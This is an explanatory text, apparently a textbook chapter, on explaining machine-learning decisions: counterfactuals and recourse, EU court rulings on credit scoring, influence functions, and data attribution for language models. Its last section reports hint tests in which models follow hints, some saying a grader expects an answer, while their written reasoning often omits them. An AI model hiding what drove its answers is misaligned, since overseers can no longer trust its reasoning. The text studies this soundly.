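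Scores can disagree even when they come from a single method. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) studies how one method's scores change with the way it blanks out parts of an image, using networks that detect floods in radar images. Evaluations of the methods can be just as unstable. Many turn a saliency map into a yes/no mask by keeping only scores above a cutoff, and *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) reports that the choice of cutoff alone can reverse which method ranks higher.

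*XAI-Units* (2025) runs attribution methods through unit tests, the small checks with known answers that programmers use to find bugs. The loan classifier could serve as one, since anyone can work out what each feature does from its public score table. A method that passes may still fail on a large network, where nobody has a score table to check it against.

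## Showing what change would reverse the decision

A refused applicant who reads a list of scores still has to work out what would have got them the loan. A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the decision. The refused applicant has three that involve a single change, because a steady income, a long-held account or a home would each have been enough. Each explanation fits in one sentence, and the applicant can use it without knowing about points or cutoffs.

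Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving such statements to everyone subject to an automated decision. In their example, an applicant who was denied a loan on an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, and argued that a lender can provide such explanations without revealing how its model works.

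### Finding the nearest change

The most useful counterfactual is usually a small change. Let *f* be a model that outputs a number, such as a credit score, let *x* be the person's data, and let *y*′ be the output they want. Wachter and colleagues look for the altered data *x*′ that solves

min over *x*′, max over λ, of λ ( *f*(*x*′) − *y*′ )² + *d*(*x*, *x*′).

The first term is large if the output misses *y*′, and the second is the distance between the altered data and the real data. A program solves this as follows:

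1. Start from random values for *x*′ and a small λ.
2. Adjust *x*′ little by little to reduce the sum. This is how a network trains, except that the input changes and the weights stay fixed.
3. Raise λ and continue until the output is close enough to *y*′.
4. Repeat from other random starts and keep the best result.

The distance they recommend is

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature *k* typically varies between people. Dividing by it makes changes in different units comparable, and adding up absolute differences tends to give solutions that change only a few features. (For a yes/no feature, the MAD is zero whenever most people have the same value, so a program needs another rule there.)

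One experiment tested several distance measures on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their previous grade average, entrance exam score and race. It looked for the changes that would have given each student an average prediction. One white student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3.

| Distance | Suggested grade average | Suggested exam score |
|---|---|---|
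| Squared differences | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared differences, adjusted for how much each feature varies | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute differences divided by the MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

No student could have a grade average of 8.4. The first distance produced this figure because exam scores cover a much wider range than grade averages, so changing the exam score added more to the distance. The last distance produced the simplest advice, which was to change only the exam score.

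For image classifiers, the smallest change that switches the label is often useless as an explanation, because it can be a tiny alteration spread over many pixels that leaves the picture looking the same. Researchers usually call such alterations adversarial perturbations, and Wachter and colleagues point out that these are also counterfactuals. The altered pictures seem to fall slightly outside the range of real images, and Wachter and colleagues didn't think counterfactuals could reliably explain image classifiers until someone found a way to describe that range.

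### How counterfactuals limit sufficient reasons

Let a reversing set be a set of features for which some change to those features alone would change the label. Every sufficient reason has to contain at least one feature from every reversing set. The proof is short:

1. Suppose a sufficient reason *S* and a reversing set *B* have no feature in common.
2. Change the features in *B* in a way that changes the label. The features in *S* all keep their values.
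3. *S* guarantees the label as long as its features keep their values, so the label can't have changed. This is a contradiction, so *S* and *B* must share a feature.

Conversely, any set *S* that shares a feature with every reversing set is a sufficient reason. If it weren't, some input with a different label would match the original on every feature in *S*. The features on which the two inputs differ would then be a reversing set with no feature in *S*.

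Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, call minimal reversing sets contrastive explanations. They describe the relation between these sets and minimal sufficient reasons as a duality, because anyone who has all of one kind can work out all of the other.

The refused applicant's minimal reversing sets are income alone, account alone and home alone, so a sufficient reason for the refusal must include all three. The applicant with a "yes" on everything would lose the loan only by losing at least 5 points. The minimal reversing sets are therefore the sets of features that total at least 5 points but would fall below 5 if any feature were removed. These five sets are also this applicant's minimal sufficient reasons. As the duality requires, any two of them share a feature.

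A few counterfactuals can also prove that no short sufficient reason exists. If there are ten reversing sets and no two share a feature, every sufficient reason must include at least one feature from each set, and therefore at least ten features.

For parity, a counterfactual needs to change only one feature, while a sufficient reason must include all of them. In other cases, the counterfactual is longer. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least one of 100 qualifications. If an applicant has all 100, any one of them is a sufficient reason for the approval, but the decision would be reversed only if the applicant lost all 100.

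Counterfactuals are often easier to compute than sufficient reasons. A program can check a proposed change by running the model once on the changed input, but to check a sufficient reason it has to rule out every exception. For a decision tree, finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard, but a program can find the smallest change by going through the branches that end in the other label and counting how many features would have to change to reach each one. For neural networks, Barceló and colleagues proved that deciding whether *k* changes are enough to reverse a decision is NP-complete, one level lower in the polynomial hierarchy than the same question about sufficient reasons.

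### Choosing among many counterfactuals

A counterfactual is short partly because it leaves out much about the model. In the law-school test, the suggested changes for two Black students included being white, which is evidence that the network's predictions for them depended on race. The suggested changes for three white students didn't include race. Wachter and colleagues warn that this omission can't be evidence that race was irrelevant, because a counterfactual describes only some of the facts a decision depends on.

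A single prediction can also have many counterfactuals to choose from. Ignatiev and colleagues tried to list all the nearest ones for 3,755 predictions by boosted trees, which are models that add up the outputs of many small decision trees. They measured distance by the number of features changed. Half of the completed lists had at least 19 entries, and the longest had 17,697. For 428 predictions, the program hadn't finished after five minutes.

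Whoever picks one of these can steer the person who receives it. A lender that wants more mortgage customers could truthfully tell the refused applicant that buying a home would reverse the decision, without mentioning the account.

The usual remedy is to give several counterfactuals that differ from each other. Wachter and colleagues recommend this and suggest using the different solutions that their search finds from different random starts. DiCE, a tool published in 2020, searches specifically for a diverse set. But giving several counterfactuals makes the explanation somewhat longer again. Because of the duality, a complete list of minimal reversing sets contains as much information as a complete list of minimal sufficient reasons. For the refused applicant, the complete list has three short items. For a majority vote in which all 21 features are "yes", changing any 11 of them reverses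 the result, so the complete list has 352,716 items.

### Changes a person can make

Researchers call a change that someone could make to get a better decision *recourse*. To find it, a program restricts the search to possible changes and measures their cost to the person:

minimise cost(*a*), subject to *f*(*v* + *a*) = the desired label and *a* in *A*(*v*).

Here *v* is the person's data, *a* is the change, and *A*(*v*) is the set of changes open to that person. *A*(*v*) excludes impossible changes, such as becoming younger or having a long-held account by next month. If no change in *A*(*v*) would reverse the decision, the person has no recourse. They may still want a counterfactual they can't act on, because it could show that the lender has the wrong data about them or gives weight to something it shouldn't.

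The formula assumes each feature can change by itself, but changing one often affects others. Suppose the refused applicant buys a home with a mortgage and no longer has low debt. The home adds 1 point and the debt takes away 2, so the score falls from 4 to 3 and the lender refuses again. Recourse methods that use a causal model, a description of which features affect others, would count the mortgage as part of the change.

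Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models, arguing that accurate ones are hard to build and even harder to explain to the public. They also point out that counterfactuals can be used to find mistakes in the data, and that a mistake in one entry usually doesn't cause mistakes in others. This is a good defence of using counterfactuals to contest decisions, but a weaker defence of using them as advice.

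Advice can also stop working when the lender retrains its model. An account or a home would take the applicant to exactly 5 points, while a steady income would take them to 7. If the new cutoff is 6, an applicant who spent the year buying a home is refused again, while one who found a steady job gets the loan. Searching for the smallest change makes this problem worse, because it favours changes that only just reverse the decision. One remedy is to require the new input to be well past the cutoff, but the applicant then has to change more, and a big enough change in the model can still lead to a refusal.

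### Counterfactuals with a guarantee

A standard counterfactual guarantees the new label only if everything else stays exactly the same. Ignatiev and colleagues add a list of the other features that have to stay the same, and prove that the rest can vary without affecting the new label. Their method has two stages, both of which use a solver:

1. Start with all the features free to change, and drop each one that isn't needed to reverse the decision. The features left are a minimal reversing set, and the solver supplies new values for them.
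2. Take the changed input and find a minimal sufficient reason for its new label. The researchers prove that one always exists that includes all the changed features. The other features in that reason are the ones that have to stay the same.

The refused applicant would get these explanations:

| Change | What has to stay the same | What can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Steady income | No past defaults | Debt, account, home |
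| Long-held account | No past defaults, low debt | Income, home |
| Owning a home | No past defaults, low debt | Income, account |

"Low debt" could replace "no past defaults" in the first row. The applicant would have known from the last row that the mortgage could be a problem, because that row includes low debt as a condition.

They compared their method with three others on 21 public datasets with about 27 features on average. The models were boosted trees and neural networks with two small hidden layers. The table shows how often each method returned a change that reversed the decision, and how many features it changed on average.

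| Method | Trees: success | Trees: features changed | Networks: success | Networks: features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With guarantee | 100% | 2.0 | 100% | 2.1 |
| DiCE | 99.97% | 2.3 | 100% | 2.1 |
| Growing Spheres | 100% | 3.5 | 98.3% | 9.8 |
| Wachter and colleagues | 92.2% | 20.6 | 89.4% | 20.1 |

The explanations in the last row are much longer than those in the 2017 paper. Ignatiev and colleagues caution against reading the table as a ranking, because the method in that row minimises the total size of the changes, not the number of features changed. They also ran it with a ready-made program that scales every feature from 0 to 1 instead of dividing by the MAD. Their own method took about 2 seconds per decision for trees and 0.3 seconds for networks, while DiCE took less than half a second for either.

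For at least 23% of DiCE's counterfactuals for trees and 9% for networks, the person could have skipped one of the suggested changes and still got the new label. This can't happen with the guaranteed method, because its reversing sets are minimal.

The guarantee makes the explanation much longer. For the neural networks, an average explanation had 2 features to change and about 21 to keep the same. Ordinary sufficient reasons for the same decisions were slightly shorter, averaging about 20 features. An ordinary counterfactual is therefore short largely because it leaves unstated the condition that nothing else changes. For 22% of the network decisions, every feature had to be fixed, so the guarantee covered only the one changed input. Choosing new values that give the new label a larger margin reduced this share to 12%.

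The guarantee also means only that no part of the suggested change is unnecessary. A different change might be easier or involve fewer features, and the applicant might be unable to make the suggested one, or it might no longer work after the classifier is retrained.

### Manipulating the search

Methods that adjust the input little by little can get stuck on a change that is smaller than any similar one, even though a very different change would be much smaller still. Slack and colleagues, who had already hidden biased rules from LIME and SHAP, showed in 2021 how a dishonest company could train a model to exploit this. An auditor who ran a counterfactual search on people's real data would find that different groups needed changes of about the same size. But if the company slightly altered the data in a way only it knew, the same search would find much smaller changes. The company could do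 this only for the groups it favoured. On loan and crime data, the changes were up to 20 times smaller for some groups.

Under this attack, we can no longer assume that the search has found the nearest change. The attack would not work on a solver that proves no nearer change exists, since its answer doesn't depend on a starting point. The two-stage method above gives only partial protection, because the minimal set it returns depends on the order in which it tests features. A lender could choose the order so that the method returned "steady income" for the refused applicant instead of "owning a home".

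### The right to an explanation in EU law

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues wrote that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gave people no binding right to an explanation of an automated decision. The regulation mentions an explanation only in a recital, an introductory passage that isn't legally binding. In 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that people do have such a right.

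A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The information the agency later gave her suggested that her credit was very good. A court in Vienna asked what the agency was required to tell her.

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions like this. The Court interpreted this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from their data. The explanation has to let them understand which of their data the system used. Its main purpose is to let them give their own view of the decision and contest it. It also has to be concise and easy to access and understand. A company can't avoid giving one by saying its system is too complicated.

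An expert appointed by the Vienna court had recommended disclosing the mathematical formula, the value given to the woman for each factor, and a list of scores from the surrounding year. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet the requirement. A lender that handed over the weights of its neural network would therefore give a complete explanation but not satisfy the law. The five-line score table in our example might well be simple enough, though the judgment doesn't discuss such a case.

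Under the judgment, the Vienna court "could" find it sufficient, for profiling of this kind, to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. This allows a counterfactual explanation but doesn't require one. A single counterfactual may be too little, because the judgment requires that people be able to understand which data the system used. If the lender says only that a home would have been enough, the refused applicant can't tell whether it used their debt or their repayment record.

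Companies can't refuse to disclose information simply by claiming it is a trade secret. They have to show it to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. The Court ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever access would reveal a trade secret. The decision also binds other national courts facing a similar issue, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

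German courts soon had to apply it. In April 2025, the regional court in Bayreuth held that a credit agency has to explain which data affected a score, how, and with what weight, according to the summary in Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's legal database. But the right covers only decisions that count as automated under the GDPR. In another 2025 case in Gesetze Bayern, the court dismissed a claim, holding that the agency doesn't have to explain its scoring if there was no such decision. Whether the right applies therefore depends largely on how a lender uses a score. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* warns that rejecting everyone below a fixed score is likely to count as an automated decision.

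A ruling in November 2025 was more specific about what an explanation must contain. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* describes the case of a person who was refused a €5,000 loan after SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency, gave them a score of 85.96%. They had no record of missed payments. The administrative court in Wiesbaden held that SCHUFA must rank the factors by their influence on the score and explain how changes to the data would alter it, but doesn't have to reveal its formula. The court gave permission to appeal.

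These two requirements need separate calculations. Shapley values could supply a ranking, but Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such scores don't reliably show the effect of a change. SCHUFA would have to run its model on changed data to find that effect.

SCHUFA announced in April 2025 that it would replace its scoring system with one that people can check for themselves. According to PPC Land, the new system reduces more than 250 possible factors to twelve and calculates the score by adding up the published points for each. Anyone refused under a published cutoff could find their counterfactuals by addition, as the applicant in our example can.

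## Explaining by examples and training data

An example-based explanation points to real cases, usually from the training data, whereas a counterfactual describes an applicant who may not exist. The lender could show the refused applicant whom they resemble, such as a past borrower with nearly the same answers or a typical borrower who failed to repay. The lender could also look for the past borrowers whose records did most to cause the classifier's refusal, but finding these causes takes a different calculation.

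### Similar cases

To find similar cases, a program needs a measure of distance. The simplest counts the features that differ. Of the lender's 32 past borrowers described earlier, one for each combination of answers, five differ from the refused applicant in a single feature. These are the nearest cases once the exact match is set aside. Three of the five repaid their loans. One also had a steady income, another a long-held account and the third a home. Since most of the nearest borrowers repaid, the comparison suggests that the lender should have approved the loan.

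Weighting each difference by its points makes this worse. The two nearest borrowers are then the one with an account and the one with a home, and both repaid. These records are real, but they don't explain the refusal, because the classifier adds up points and never compares applicants. Similar cases faithfully explain a decision only if the classifier decides by comparing cases.

Counting differences works badly for images because shifting a photograph slightly can change nearly every pixel. Programs usually compare the lists of numbers that a network computes from the images instead. Two images then count as similar if their lists are similar, whether or not they look alike to a person.

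### Typical cases and prototype networks

A prototype is a typical case that stands for many others. MMD-critic, a method from 2016, chooses a few prototypes that together resemble the whole dataset, then adds "criticisms", which are unusual cases that the prototypes represent badly. The criticisms are included so that readers don't assume every case looks like a prototype.

Some networks use prototypes to make their decisions. The best known is ProtoPNet, the kind of image classifier that Rudin favours. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes how it works:

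1. The network turns a photograph into a grid, with a list of numbers for each region.
2. It compares every region with each of its prototypes. A prototype is the list of numbers for one patch of a training photograph.
3. For each prototype, it converts the distance to the closest region into a similarity score. A smaller distance gives a higher score.
4. A final layer multiplies the similarity scores by weights and adds them up to get a total for each label.

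The network can then show parts of the bird beside the parts of training birds they resemble. The comparison is faithful because the label depends on these scores. But ProtoPNet learns 10 prototypes per label, so a network for 200 species has 2,000. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of these networks, says nobody knows how to choose the number of prototypes. Adding more makes them harder to read but tends to make the network more accurate.

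The matched parts often don't look alike to people. In one example from the review, ProtoTree, which arranges its comparisons in a decision tree, gave similarity scores of 0.960 to 0.993 to parts that a person might see as unrelated. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), 15 people judged whether prototypes helped them identify a class. They found only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's fully useful.

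One patch may not show what a prototype stands for, since a patch of red wing could represent the colour, the feathers or the shape. *This Looks Like Those* (2023) showed several patches for each prototype instead. People in its user study were right 62.1% of the time with several patches and 51.5% of the time with ProtoPNet's single patch, which is no better than guessing. Showing several patches makes the explanation longer, but it lets a reader look for what they have in common.

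A larger study, *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), collected human judgments on 1,104 pairs. In its main experiment, people only chose which of two methods' prototypes were easier to interpret, so the results could rank the methods but couldn't show that any of them was good enough.

### What would happen without a training case

The direct way to measure how a training case affected a prediction is to remove the case, retrain the model and compare the new prediction with the original. Researchers call this leave-one-out retraining. Checking every case in a dataset of 20,000 past borrowers would mean training 20,000 more models.

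Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimated the answer without retraining, using a technique from the statistics of the 1970s and 80s. Let *L*(*z*, θ) be the loss on case *z*, meaning the penalty for a bad prediction, when the model has parameters θ. Training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise *R*(θ), the average loss over *n* cases. The influence function comes from asking how θ̂ would move if one case counted slightly more:

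1. Add ε*L*(*z*, θ) to the average loss, where ε is a small number. The best parameters move from θ̂ to θ̂ + Δ.
2. At a minimum the slope is zero, so ∇*R*(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ̂ + Δ) = 0. Here ∇ means the gradient, the list of slopes for all the parameters.
3. The slope of *R* was zero at θ̂. After a small move Δ it is about *H*Δ, where *H* is the Hessian, which measures how fast the slope changes. So *H*Δ + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ̂) ≈ 0.
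4. Solving for Δ gives Δ ≈ −ε*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, θ̂).
5. Each case has a weight of 1/*n* in the average, so removing *z* means setting ε to −1/*n*. The parameters then move by about (1/*n*)*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, θ̂).
6. Multiplying this by the slope of the loss on a new case gives the estimated change in that loss:

(1/*n*) ∇*L*(*z*_new, θ̂)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂).

For a model with one parameter, the Hessian is a single number, the curvature of the average loss. If the loss curves sharply, one case can't move the minimum far. For a model with *p* parameters, the Hessian is a *p* × *p* table of numbers, because changing one parameter can change the slope of the loss with respect to another.

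For example, suppose a lender predicts how many days late borrowers will pay, and gives the same number θ for everyone. Five past borrowers paid 2, 4, 6, 8 and 20 days late. If the loss is ½(θ − *z*)², the best θ is the mean, 8. For the borrower who paid 20 days late, the slope is 8 − 20 = −12, and the curvature is 1. The formula estimates that removing this borrower would change the mean by −12/5 = −2.4, to 5.6. The mean of the other four is actually 5, a change of −12/4 = −3. The estimate is too small because the formula still includes the removed borrower's curvature, so it divides by 5 instead of 4. With 1,000 borrowers, it would divide by 1,000 instead of 999, and the error would hardly matter.

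Now suppose a new borrower pays 3 days late. The slope of the loss on this borrower is 8 − 3 = 5, so the formula estimates that removing the 20-day borrower would change the loss by 5 × (−2.4) = −12. Removing that record actually lowers the loss from 12.5 to 2, a change of −10.5, so the record made this prediction worse. A positive change would mean that the record helped.

For a network with a million parameters, the Hessian has a trillion entries, so Koh and Liang never write it out. They approximate the product of *H*⁻¹ and the new case's gradient once, then combine it with the gradient of each training case.

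A training example's influence on a prediction can differ greatly from its similarity to the input. In a model that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, Koh and Liang found training images of 7s that made the model less confident that another 7 was a 7. A search for similar images would have returned them as support for the label.

### Gradient tracing

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, proposed a method called TracIn that does without the Hessian. A network learns in small steps. A step of size η on case *z* changes the parameters by −η∇*L*(*z*, θ), so it changes the loss on a new case by about

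−η ∇*L*(*z*_new, θ) · ∇*L*(*z*, θ).

If the lender's model is at 8 and takes a step of size 0.1 on the 20-day borrower, θ rises to 9.2. The loss on the 3-day borrower rises by 6 according to the formula, and the actual rise is 6.72. Adding up these changes over all of training gives each case's share of the total change in loss. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, compares this to integrated gradients, which similarly divide a change in output among features.

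The exact version of TracIn assumes that each training step uses a single case. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, calls this unrealistic because training one case at a time would be far too slow. In practice, TracIn adds up the products of gradients computed from a few copies of the model saved during training.

TracIn also estimates something different from leave-one-out retraining. It estimates the effect a case had when it was used in training, whereas leave-one-out retraining measures how the model would have turned out without it. If two documents state the same fact, both can get high TracIn scores even though removing either one alone would change nothing.

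### How well the estimates predict retraining

Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched the results of retraining for a simple linear classifier of digits. They also tested a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters. For the 100 most influential training cases, the correlation between the estimated and actual changes in loss was 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match.

The match was much worse for larger networks. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, repeated the test on several designs. For one digit image, the correlation was 0.95 with the small network but 0.24 with ResNet-50, which has 50 layers. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, it was below 0.15. The training method also mattered. On a small set of flower measurements, the correlation was 0.97 for a network trained with a penalty on large weights and 0.51 without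 it.

Part of the trouble is that the reference measurement is itself unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the ImageNet network for two more passes through all the training data, without removing any of it, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68. They doubted that anyone could measure the effect of one photograph among 1.2 million against changes of that size.

Bae, Ng and colleagues argue in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) that the estimates answer a different question fairly accurately. The derivation assumes that training reached the one best set of parameters, but a neural network can have many such sets, and training usually stops early. To make the calculation work, researchers also add a term to the Hessian that in effect keeps the parameters near their current values. The estimates therefore describe roughly how the new prediction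 would change if we adjusted the trained network to do worse on one case, while keeping its other predictions and its weights close to what they were. Bae and colleagues call this change the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). The table shows how well influence estimates matched each reference on digit images.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from the trained weights | PBRF |
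|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

These tests removed random cases, 20 for each network. Most random cases have little effect on any one prediction, so the first two columns are probably lower and noisier than they would be for the most influential cases, but the contrast with the last column is still very large. Bae and colleagues say that the PBRF is good enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled data. It is less useful for someone who wants to know whether the lender would have refused them without a particular record in the training data, because that question is about retraining.

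*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) predicts much more accurately than earlier methods how removing training data would change a model's output. It fixes the random starting parameters and the order of the data, so that the same data always produce the same model. It then calculates exactly how a tiny change in the weight given to each training case would carry through every step of training. Ilyas and Engstrom tested it by removing random sets of 1% of the training data and retraining. For an image classifier, the predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the retrained results, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

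MAGIC needs the whole training process, so an outside auditor with only the finished model can't use it. Training also has to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, which many standard procedures don't do without modification. The calculation works backwards from one prediction at a time, so explaining many predictions takes a lot of computation.

### Tracing what language models learned

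*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that checking a method against leave-one-out retraining takes hundreds of training runs for language models, even when the check is approximate. Researchers often plant or remove known evidence instead, and check whether the method finds it.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, which it could have learned only from the documents that stated them. A gradient method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when one document stated each fact, but less than 10% when 50 did. The rate for EK-FAC, which approximates influence functions, fell from 70% to 45%. BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, did well throughout, helped by the distinctive names in the invented facts.

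The gradient methods did badly partly because they average over a whole document when only a few words state the fact. The usual loss also gives almost no weight to words that the model already predicts confidently, and after training these may include the fact itself. Yu and colleagues changed the loss and counted only the highest-scoring words. Depending on the method, this increased the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. On a separate benchmark, they also retrained the model without the documents that TRAK ranked highest. This cut the model's factual accuracy by 40% when TRAK used the new loss, compared with 8% when it used the usual one.

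Results are weaker for models trained from scratch on ordinary text. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a grammatical pattern or a fact. They checked what share of the ten most influential sentences came from the set they had removed. The share reached 86% for phrases like "there are few cars", but 30% for words like "himself" and at most 35% for facts. In one test, for a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two places and 19% mentioned both.

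Some of these indirect matches may be real causes. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, set aside every sentence that directly showed a grammatical pattern and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest. After retraining, the model's accuracy on the pattern fell by a median of 12 percentage points more than when they removed randomly chosen similar sentences. Removing the sentences that BM25 chose lowered accuracy less. This is good evidence that influence functions can find causes that a search for matching words would miss, at least in a model with 67 million parameters.

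No method works best on every task. BM25 often does well at tracing facts because the right document repeats words from the question. When Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the documents to remove this advantage, gradient methods beat BM25. On their largest model, though, comparing the network's internal numbers for two texts did about as well as the best gradient method. When the researchers looked for toxic training examples, gradient methods often picked out polite refusals of toxic requests, which resemble the toxic examples in style.

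Text matching can still be useful if nobody treats it as proof of influence. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches trillions of words and word fragments of training text for passages that a model has reproduced word for word. A match shows that the passage was in the training text, but not that the model would have written something else without it. The search can also miss a copy with small changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming variables in longer pieces of code broke the matches into short fragments that many files shared, so the true source no longer ranked first.

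### How long an example is

A list of influential cases can be very short and useful. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital, after removing most of the children from the training data. Three of the four remaining children had returned, and the model misclassified many other children. For one such mistake, those four children's records were 30 to 40 times as influential as any others. The model's weights didn't make the problem obvious, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the feature for being a child.

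But each item in such a list is a whole case, and the reader has to work out which part of it matters and may guess wrong. A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and high contains about 150,000 numbers, and a document can run to many pages. In another test by Koh and Liang, one of the training images that most helped a network recognise a fish was a photograph of a dog. The part that matters can even be invisible. They reversed the network's label for 57% of the test images they tried by changing one training image too slightly for anyone to see, with a separate change for each test image.

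The list can also be long. In Dai and colleagues' study, the indirect evidence for each grammatical pattern was 60,000 sentences, about 2.5% of the training text. If 50 documents state the same fact, a short list of the most influential ones can leave out most of the evidence. A description of what the documents have in common is then more useful, but somebody has to write it and check that it is true.

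### Privacy

Showing someone a training case also reveals another person's data. The review *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that influence functions directly breach privacy when they display training cases. Even learning that someone's record is in the data can be harmful. If a hospital trained a model on people with a particular disease, anyone in the training data probably has it.

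*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) describes how an attacker could find out whether a model was trained on a particular person's record. The attacker submits the person's details and asks for the most influential training case. If the system returns the same record, that person was certainly in the training data. Other attacks of this kind infer membership from indirect signs and can be wrong. An attacker can also submit made-up details and collect the records the system returns.

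A past borrower's five yes/no answers are unlikely to identify them, but a real loan file with a salary, an employer and an address could do so immediately. Removing those details might also remove whatever made the case relevant.

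## Asking a language model to explain itself

A user can ask a language model to explain a decision in ordinary words and choose the length of the explanation. If asked for one sentence, the model will write one, even if one sentence can't explain the decision. The size of a sufficient reason, however, depends on the classifier, because if a feature that matters is left out, the remaining features no longer guarantee the decision. A written explanation provides no such guarantee. If someone labelled every input by flipping a coin, a language model could still write a fluent but false sentence explaining any of the labels.

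A short account can also be true. "An odd number of features are yes" explains a parity decision, even though a sufficient reason for that decision has to list every feature. "The applicant has too much debt" is about as short, but it is false for the refused loan applicant, who has low debt.

It also matters when the account is written and which system writes it. A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. If a lender has a language model decide on applications and write out its reasoning before each answer, that reasoning, called a chain of thought, can influence the decision. A justification requested afterwards can't have influenced the decision, though it may still describe it correctly. If the lender instead keeps its score table and has a language model write the refusal letters, the model can only guess the reasons from the application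 form and the outcome, unless it can read or run the table.

### The hint test

Reasoning that comes before an answer can still leave out whatever decided it. Researchers usually test for this by adding an influence they know about:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. If the new answer matches the hint, count the hint as having influenced it.
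4. Among these cases, work out how often the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the history of this test. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that suggested answers and other biasing features in a question could change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

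Young ran the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the cases where it changed their answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and also depended on the hint.

| What the hint told the model | Answers changed | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
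| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The rates depend heavily on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young's main figures come from a language model acting as judge. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models, gave 82.6% overall. For Qwen3.5-27B, the rate was 68.3% by the first method and 98.9% by the second.

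Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the 39% reported in 2025, perhaps partly because his hints were more explicit. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also couldn't reproduce the 2025 figure with a current judge model, but came close when an older model judged the same texts. The 25% and 39% are therefore better evidence that models omit influences than of how often they omit them.

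Anthropic reported in 2025 that the test no longer worked on its newer models because they had largely stopped using hints. Redwood Research's 2026 replication found that all 30 models it covered, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, still followed some wrong hints. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them. But for these and many other recent models, outsiders can see only a summary of the reasoning, which may omit a hint that the full text mentioned.

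Models were also less likely to acknowledge a hint when it was correct, typically by 34 percentage points. Some might have reached the right answer without the hint, but the gap was still 19 points after Redwood Research removed the questions that models answered correctly on a second try without it. Tests that use only wrong hints, like Young's, may therefore make written reasoning look more complete than it usually is.

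People who read only the final answer learn much less. In a rougher keyword count, Young found the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%.

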